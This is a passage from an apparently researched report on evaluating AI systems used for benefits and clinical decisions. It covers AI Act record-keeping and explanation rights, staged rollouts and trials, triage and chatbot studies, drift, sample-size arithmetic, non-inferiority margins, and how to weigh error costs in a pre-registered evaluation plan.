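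Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model on the benchmark's labels. Its AUROC on right decisions was 0.69, and it caught about a third of incomplete justifications while wrongly rejecting 16% of complete ones. This is an improvement, but an agency using such a model to check its notices would still miss most incomplete justifications.

### Legal duties to keep logs and give reasons

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement takes effect for benefits systems on 2 December 2027, and follows the same dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

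The duty to keep logs leaves open much of what they must contain. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. These purposes concern the system as a whole, so a log could serve them without containing everything Ms Hale's tribunal needs. The engineering guide *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the choice depends on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Technical standards could provide that guidance, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

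*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures arise in delegation and oversight. In Ms Hale's case, such a log might not show that the official never opened the letter.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems (Bauer Group, *Record-Keeping*). Six months may be too short for a benefits agency. If Ms Hale appeals after four months and the hearing takes place five months later, an agency that kept the logs for only six months could have deleted them before the hearing.

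European law also gives people rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask what role a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR right to the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a contrast pair.

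The United States has no single equivalent of Article 12, and duties depend on the type of decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of a completed application, and an applicant it refuses is entitled to specific reasons. The official commentary on the Act's main regulation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A plausible explanation that a model generated afterwards would not meet that requirement if other factors led to the refusal. Lenders must generally keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

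The OMB memo of April 2025 gave federal agencies one year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including human review and appeal where appropriate. The memo doesn't bind the state and county offices that decide food-benefit applications. Federal food-benefit regulations require those offices to explain in writing why they refused an application and to let the household examine its case file before a hearing. The regulations predate language models, so a hearing officer may have to decide whether the file includes the prompt, the model's findings and the guidance its search returned.

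## Do test results predict performance in use?

An agency that keeps good records can check whether a system decides real applications as well as it decided the test scenarios. Its performance can differ a lot because scenarios are usually complete and legible, while real files have blurred scans and missing pages. The people who use the system may also ignore or misread its output. Organisations therefore introduce a system in stages, so that few people are at risk while its behaviour is still uncertain.

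| Stage | What it adds to the stage before | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside the current process | Performance on real cases as they arrive | How people respond to the system |
| Limited supervised use | How officials and applicants respond | What would have happened without the system |
| Randomised or staged trial | The system's effect on decisions and outcomes | Whether the effect lasts or holds elsewhere |
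| Monitoring | Changes over time and rare failures | The system's effect, once nobody works without it |

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes a similar sequence with five levels, from laboratory tests to certification with ongoing review. A product recommendation that users can ignore may stay at the first or second level. Decisions about welfare eligibility need a monitored field trial and then ongoing review, because the harm they can cause is hard to reverse. But the paper doesn't require the field trial to have a comparison group, so the trial might not separate the system's effect from other changes during the same months.

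### What each stage involves

When a system runs unseen, it decides every new case, but the people handling the case don't see its decision. A 2025 study by Nover and colleagues tested a model this way. According to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the study covered nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. More than 500 nurses predicted at triage whether the hospital would admit each patient, and the researchers compared their predictions with those of the model, which was trained on over a million earlier visits.

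Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time, with a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. The model was right 85.4% of the time, with a sensitivity of 70.8%. These figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of patients, so predicting "no admission" for every patient would have been right about 80% of the time. They also imply that the model's specificity was about 89%, so it made fewer errors of both kinds than the nurses.

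Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone. This combination was only calculated, so it doesn't show what nurses would do if they saw the model's prediction on their screens. Mount Sinai planned to test that next by measuring how long patients waited once staff used the model in their daily work.

In limited supervised use, a few officials see the system's recommendations, and someone checks each decision before it takes effect. The agency decides beforehand what would make it stop the pilot. In a hiring example from *The Evidence Ladder*, the employer pauses the tool if any group's selection rate falls below an agreed threshold for two weeks in a row, and logs complaints and every manager override. A pilot like this can show that officials never open the system's explanation, or that applicants don't understand its letters. But pilots often start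 in well-resourced places with keen staff, and the extra checking hides mistakes that would reach applicants in ordinary use.

A randomised trial randomly selects which cases get the new system, as in the Wisconsin bail study. If officials would apply what they learn from the system to their other cases, the agency can randomise whole offices instead of individual cases. In a staged trial, every office eventually gets the system, in random order, so the agency can compare offices that have switched with those still waiting.

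Suppose two offices each take 60 days to decide an application. One starts using an AI system, and its time falls to 50 days. Over the same months, the other office's time falls to 55 days because fewer people are applying. The system's estimated effect is therefore a saving of about five days, rather than the ten that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. With only two offices, even the five-day difference could be due to chance, so a real trial needs many more.

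### AI triage in emergency departments

In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna published a systematic review of 27 studies of AI and other digital tools for triage. Only four were similar enough to pool. These four tested how well AI predicts critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments, and their pooled AUROC was 0.874. Results varied so widely that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that compared AI directly with conventional triage, the AI's AUROC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

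Ashour and El-Banna conclude that such figures don't establish that AI is better at the thresholds clinicians use, that it improves patients' outcomes, or that it is ready for use. For a patient to benefit from a better ranking, a nurse has to accept the recommended level, a doctor has to come sooner as a result, and earlier treatment has to help.

The review also estimates that, at a chosen threshold, hospitals using AI might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four more false alarms for each extra illness found. That could be worthwhile, unless the false alarms delay care for other urgent patients. But these numbers are based on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

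Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool in daily use at three emergency departments in one US health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and analyses their financial effects. The tool uses information that nurses already collect when a patient arrives, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint. It estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can choose a different level.

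The departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Emergency departments can often treat patients at levels 4 and 5 in a separate fast track, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest. This would explain why stays became shorter when nurses moved patients out of level 3. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of the 19-minute reduction to the tool.

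The design makes that figure uncertain. For a department that started in spring, the 180 days before cover mostly autumn and winter, and the 180 days after cover mostly summer. The adoption dates run from one spring to another, so for at least two of the three departments the study probably compared a winter with a summer. The earliest "before" period also fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when US emergency departments saw fewer patients than usual. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only as far as the researchers measured them.

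The mix of patients may also have changed. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, although visits rose by 7,840. If all the additional visits had been for minor complaints, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen to about 30% without any tool, which would account for more than half of the increase.

Faster care is an improvement only if the new triage levels are right. A tool that wrongly sent heart attack patients to the fast track could also shorten the median stay. Levin and colleagues analyse patient flow and money, which can't show whether the levels are right. A hospital should also compare, before and after adopting the tool, how many patients at levels 4 and 5 later needed intensive care or emergency surgery.

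The estimated financial gain depends heavily on assumptions about costs. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, mainly because there were more visits. The extra operating margin was $12.6 million if most of a hospital's costs stay fixed when more patients come, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the hospital the same amount. Both figures also include visits that might have returned without the tool as the pandemic eased. The paper's authors include employees of Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, two medical diagnostics companies.

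### Medical advice from a chatbot

When members of the public use a system without a professional, the gap between test results and performance in use can be much larger. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice.

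Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
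|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. Users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone. The control group chose the right action about as often as users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher.

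Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of these. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. When a conversation mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer included one at most about half the time. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

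Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. This problem doesn't affect the gap in choosing the right action, which was much smaller and, for Llama 3, could have been due to chance.

The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that the scores had almost no relationship with how well people did with the models. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

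They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose an action, and did not predict whether people named a relevant condition.

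All three models are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The participants were also healthy people reading a script. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms more vividly, or might panic and leave out more. Either way, the public could not have obtained the scores the models achieved alone, because nobody at home has a complete, well-written description of their own case.

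A benefits agency would make the equivalent mistake if it tested a chatbot on Ms Hale's full file and then offered it to applicants who don't know that taxi fares matter. To test the service it plans to offer, the agency has to let real applicants type their own questions.

### Simulated diagnosis and the conditions for doctors

In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO produced impressive-looking results in a simulation. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians. The simulation used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the system starts with a short summary and must request any further findings or test results. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the system requests.

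MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A cost-saving version scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. Physicians scored 22% without textbooks or online references and 36% with them.

Access to references closed almost a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system, which shows how much a human baseline depends on working conditions. The physicians were generalists, as International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) notes, and the study did not include specialist teams. The 36% is a fair estimate of what one generalist can do alone with references, but it does not reflect current hospital care, where a generalist would usually ask a specialist about a patient this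 puzzling.

Journals also choose cases because they are unusual. On a second set, made up of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its lead fell from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a different study, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The leads in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the systems, cases and scoring all differed.

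The gatekeeper also makes the interview easier than a real one. It understands medical terms and looks up the answer in a complete file, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or not realise that a medicine matters. Since Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than real people, MAI-DxO's 83% could fall considerably when it talks to patients. But the MAI-DxO study is stronger evidence than an exam, because the system had to work out what to ask.

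Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test MAI-DxO with patients, though it has given no start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This would test how the system interviews real patients. To learn whether its advice helps patients recover sooner, the hospital would then need a trial in which that advice influences only some patients' care.

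### When applicants, rules or models change

Even a good trial measures performance only during the months it ran. *Drift* is any later change that makes those results a poor guide to current performance.

| What changes | Example | How the agency can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants | More people have costs that appear only in a letter | Experts review a random sample of recent decisions |
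| The rules | The income limit rises from $2,000 to $2,100 | Staff add scenarios just below and above the new limit |
| The system | The supplier updates the model | Staff rerun a fixed set of scenarios every week |

A change in who applies can lower accuracy even if the system works exactly as before. Suppose a system is right on 95% of applications that list every cost on the form, but on only 60% of those that give a cost in a letter. If 10% of applications include such a letter, its accuracy is 91.5%. If a charity then tells dialysis patients about the hardship exception and the share with a letter rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 81%.

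Rerunning the old scenarios would not reveal the fall in accuracy, because the system still gives the same answers to them. The agency could have predicted the fall if it had reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of application. For the same reason, a pilot in one district may not predict accuracy in another district where more applicants are ill.

People also adapt to a system. Applicants learn which words get a quick approval, and officials who rarely see an error may start to approve recommendations without reading them. The agency can detect unread approvals by planting errors in the recommendations, but only if it keeps doing so after launch.

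Appeals and audits take months, so agencies often watch quicker signals, such as the share of applications granted or the share of recommendations that officials overrule. A sudden change in these is a reason to review cases, but it doesn't prove a fault. If the grant rate rises from 20% to 30%, the system may have become too lenient, or more of the applicants may qualify. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends that organisations set triggers in advance for retraining or withdrawing a system.

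### When a useful alert looks wrong

Monitoring is also harder when the system changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a warning system watches 1,000 hospital patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra help. It flags 170 patients, including 80 of those 100. While staff can't see the flags, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 47%.

The hospital then shows the alerts to staff, who treat the flagged patients early. The next table shows what the records would contain, depending on how well the treatment works.

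| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Patients who deteriorate | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 47% |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 24% |
| Three-quarters | 40 | 50% | 12% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the system and the staff have kept 80 patients from deteriorating, but every alert looks like a false alarm and every recorded deterioration looks like a miss. A hospital that monitored only these two measures would switch off the system when it was doing the most good. Retraining the model on these records would also be dangerous, because it could learn that the patients it used to flag are safe.

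Alerts can also look more accurate than they are. Staff decide two of the emergency triage tool's outcomes, admission to hospital and admission to intensive care. If a doctor admits a borderline patient partly because the tool recommended an urgent level, the admission will count as a correct prediction.

Benefits agencies face the same problem. If a system flags a likely overpayment and an official phones the household, the household may correct its reported income before any overpayment occurs. The record then shows a flag but no overpayment, so the flag looks like a mistake.

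Recording what staff did after each alert helps separate prevented harm from false alarms, but it can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered anyway. A randomised trial compares whole groups, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which patients the alerts helped. If 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate on wards without the alerts and 60 of 1,000 on wards with them, the alerts prevented about 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, apart from chance differences between the groups.

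Once clinicians believe the alerts save lives, they may refuse to withhold them from a comparison group. The best time to run the trial is therefore before every ward has the system. If the hospital planned a gradual rollout anyway, introducing the system ward by ward in random order costs little extra. Once every ward has it, the hospital can still count deteriorations across all patients, but it can no longer be sure whether a change came from the alerts, the patients or the season.

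## How many cases are needed, and how do the results become a verdict?

A well-designed trial or test can still be too small to support a decision. The number of cases it needs depends on how rare the worst error has to be and on how small a difference between systems would change the agency's choice.

### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose a system makes no serious errors on 300 independent cases. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. A system with an error rate of p gets through n cases without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and for p = 1% and n = 300 this is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above 1%. After a clean result, the upper limit is roughly

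3/n

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it at a time when some were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful model outputs. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 trials without an error, or 473 if there is one error. Bringing it below 0.1% takes ten times as many error-free trials. Good systems can also fail by chance. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error, so an agency should plan for more cases and allow a few errors.

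Only cases where the error could occur count towards the total. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 households qualified for the hardship exception, and the system can wrongly refuse the exception only to households that qualify. A random sample would need about 3,000 applications to include 300 from such households.

For very rare errors, using harder test cases helps more than adding extra ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark where unsafe systems have a harm rate of 0.1% and safe ones 0.05%.

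### Variants and repeated runs

A developer can turn 30 applications into 300 scenarios by writing ten versions of each. If the system always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and even with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is nearly 10%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. It reports no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Splitting the same results by test condition gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its verdict on the 20 components.

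Results on related cases usually agree only partly, so the evaluator has to measure how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does this with clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when results within a group are similar. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected margin was three times the uncorrected one, as one would expect with a ninth as many independent questions.

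Ten runs of one application count as one case, so the evaluator should average the runs for each case before comparing cases. Repeats reduce the noise in each case's score. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

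*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a test's own questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the test's questions without differing significantly on the wider set. An agency needs to know accuracy on the wider set, because its future applicants aren't in the test. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute both recommend hierarchical statistical models, which separately estimate the variation between runs and between cases.

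### Better, or not much worse?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two systems that judge the same cases, at the usual 5% standard, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × q / d²

independent cases, where q is the share of discordant cases, which exactly one system gets right. If q is 10%, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 870 cases, and detecting one point takes about 7,850.

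A verdict is harder to reach when the outcome is rare. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, some of whom had help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit, though it gave evidence against a large increase in failures.

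A *superiority* test checks whether the new system is better, while a *non-inferiority* test checks that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. An agency might accept a system that is slightly less accurate if it decides in a day instead of a month. The table uses a margin of two percentage points.

| 95% interval for new accuracy minus old | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +5 | Superior |
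| −1 to +3 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
| −4 to +2 | Neither shown |
| −1.8 to −0.2 | Non-inferior, although it is worse |

People most often misread the third row. The difference isn't significant, but the new system could be four points worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance, includes a result like the one in the last row among the possible outcomes, although it looks contradictory.

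The margin should be based on how much harm the agency is willing to accept. With 20,000 applications a year, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 400 more wrong decisions annually. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European medicines regulator, warns against choosing an arbitrary margin to suit what a trial can achieve. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a serious loss, the researchers should say so. EMA also rejects widening the margin on the basis of assumed advantages elsewhere, and rarely accepts switching the aim of a trial from superiority to non-inferiority once it has begun.

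Researchers don't always meet this standard. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a Swedish trial of cutting unnecessary tests in intensive care, sets a margin of three percentage points for deaths, so a successful result could still be compatible with almost 30 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The researchers argue that earlier studies showed no sign of harm and that they will check safety monthly, but also that a margin of one or two points would need a trial several times larger.

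Easy cases are another danger, because they make every system look non-inferior. An evaluator can check for this by including a deliberately poor system. If the test can't distinguish that system from the current process, a pass doesn't show that the new system is acceptable.

Evaluators also have to settle the analysis in advance. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), ChatGPT was non-inferior to two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage in all three phases of the illness. When the researchers reduced ChatGPT's probabilities to the four categories the specialists had used, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

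### One set of results, three winners

Suppose the agency tests three systems on 1,000 applications from households above the income limit. Of these, 100 qualify. Another 300 have savings above $10,000, and the law forbids granting them the benefit. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rule program | Prompted model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grants, out of 100 | 60 | 95 | 85 |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 5 | 15 |
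| Wrong grants, out of 900 | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Forbidden grants, out of 300 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Same decision in all ten runs | 100% | 85% | 95% |

The agency could combine these results in four ways.

| Method | Rule program | Prompted model | Hybrid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy and consistency | 97.5 | 87.8 | 94.8 | Rule program |
| Cost, at $3,000 per wrong refusal and $1,000 per wrong grant | $130,000 | $105,000 | $85,000 | Hybrid |
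| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.081 | Prompted model |
| Fixed minimums | Fails | Fails | Passes | Hybrid |

The program that refuses 40% of the people who qualify ranks first on the *weighted score*. Consistency mostly determines the result, even though the score seems to weight it and accuracy equally, because consistency varies by 15 points between systems and accuracy by only 4.5.

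*Net benefit* is the number of true positives per case, minus the number of false positives per case times the threshold odds:

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The threshold t is the lowest probability of qualifying at which the agency would grant the benefit. An agency with a threshold of 10% accepts nine wrong grants for each right one, so each wrong grant counts one-ninth as much as a right one. For the prompted model, this gives 0.095 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.085. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives a medical example. A man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

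*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends always reporting a measure such as net benefit, which allows a system to be compared with making the same decision for everyone. Here, granting every application and refusing every application would both score zero.

Cost and net benefit rank the systems differently in the table only because they use different weights. A wrong refusal counts three times as much as a wrong grant in the costs, and nine times as much at the 10% threshold. If both methods use the same ratio of these weights, they always produce the same ranking. The rule program ranks first if the ratio is below 1.2, the hybrid between 1.2 and 5, and the prompted model above 5.

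*Fixed minimums* are requirements that gains elsewhere cannot offset. For example, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that a system should process documents automatically only if the upper limit on each critical error, such as a wrong amount or currency, is low enough.

In the invented test, the agency wants 95% confidence that a system grants at least 75% of qualifying applications and makes forbidden grants in fewer than 1% of the cases where they are possible. The rule program fails the first requirement, and the prompted model fails the second. The hybrid meets both. It correctly granted 85 of 100 qualifying applications, so the lower limit on its success rate is about 78%. It made no forbidden grants to 300 high-savings households, so the upper limit on its rate of forbidden grants is just under 1%. If the agency had required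 an 80% success rate, the hybrid would have failed because 100 cases provide too little evidence, but the same success rate on 200 qualifying households would have been enough.

### Who sets the weights?

The developer shouldn't choose the ratio, because the ratio can determine which product wins. The agency isn't neutral either, since it pays for wrong grants while applicants are harmed by wrong refusals. It should consult applicants and the officials who answer for public money, then publish the ratio before the test. The agency doesn't set a weight for any outcome that the law already forbids.

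People will still disagree about the ratio. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) notes that thresholds can vary from one patient or clinician to another, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019) notes that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications. But the parties may not need to agree. The hybrid has the lowest cost whether the ratio is 4, as applicants' groups might want, or 2, as the finance department might.

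The best argument for a single score is that the agency has to make a single decision. If it reports ten measures without weights, a vendor can advertise whichever one its product wins on, and officials will still weigh them without disclosing how. Fixed minimums have drawbacks too. A 75% minimum, for example, fails a system that scores 74%, passes one that scores 76%, and gives no extra credit for reaching 99%.

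*R-BED*, an untested proposal by an independent researcher, rejects composite scores, arguing that good evidence in one area can't make up for missing evidence in another and that business benefits can't offset a prohibited harm. The first objection is convincing for a weighted average like the one above, where a perfect consistency score masked 40 wrong refusals. But it doesn't rule out weighing ordinary errors against each other. A reasonable compromise is to apply the minimums first, then compare the remaining systems by net benefit over the range of ratios that people defend.

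The upper limits belong only in the first step. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using them in cost calculations can lead to bad decisions. If an agency assumed a 1% rate of serious errors for every system that made none in 300 cases, it would plan for 200 serious errors in 20,000 applications. That is probably far too many, and the agency could reject a safe system only because its test was small.

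### A plan written before the test

Writing the plan first prevents the evaluator from choosing the margin, weights or measures to suit the results. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important medical information, shows how to handle changes to the plan. The researchers registered their plan publicly before the second phase of data collection, then listed every departure from it, including an added system prompt and a planned check they never ran.

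A plan for the benefits agency could fit on a page.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the hybrid replace the rule program for households above the income limit? |
| Arms | Officials using the rule program, as now; officials using the hybrid; the prompted model alone; a program that refuses everyone, as a check on the test |
| Cases | 2,000 random applications from last year, one per household and none used in development, with about 200 that qualify and 600 with high savings |
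| Measures | Wrong refusals, wrong grants, silent errors, consistency over ten runs, and staff time per case |
| Minimums | With 95% confidence, at least 75% of qualifying households granted, and forbidden grants to fewer than 1% of households with high savings |
| Analysis | Paired comparison of accuracy between the first two arms, with a two-point margin; error costs with a wrong refusal counted two, three and four times as heavily as a wrong grant |

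The formula above gives 1,963 cases for a two-point margin if 10% of cases are discordant and the two arms are equally accurate. With 600 high-savings households, the second minimum allows one forbidden grant but not two. Each further comparison with the other arms adds another chance of a false positive. The evaluator can correct for this with Holm's method, which *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies to every pair of systems. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.017 instead of 0.05.

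The plan also commits the agency to a decision for each result.

| Result for officials using the hybrid | Decision |
|---|---|
| They don't meet both minimums | Keep the current process, and test a corrected version on new cases |
| They meet both, but non-inferiority isn't shown | Keep the current process, and decide whether a larger test on new cases is worth the cost |
| They meet both and are non-inferior, with lower error costs at all three ratios | Start a supervised pilot |
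| They meet both and are non-inferior, but error costs aren't lower at all three ratios | Start a pilot only if the hybrid saves at least ten minutes of staff time per case |
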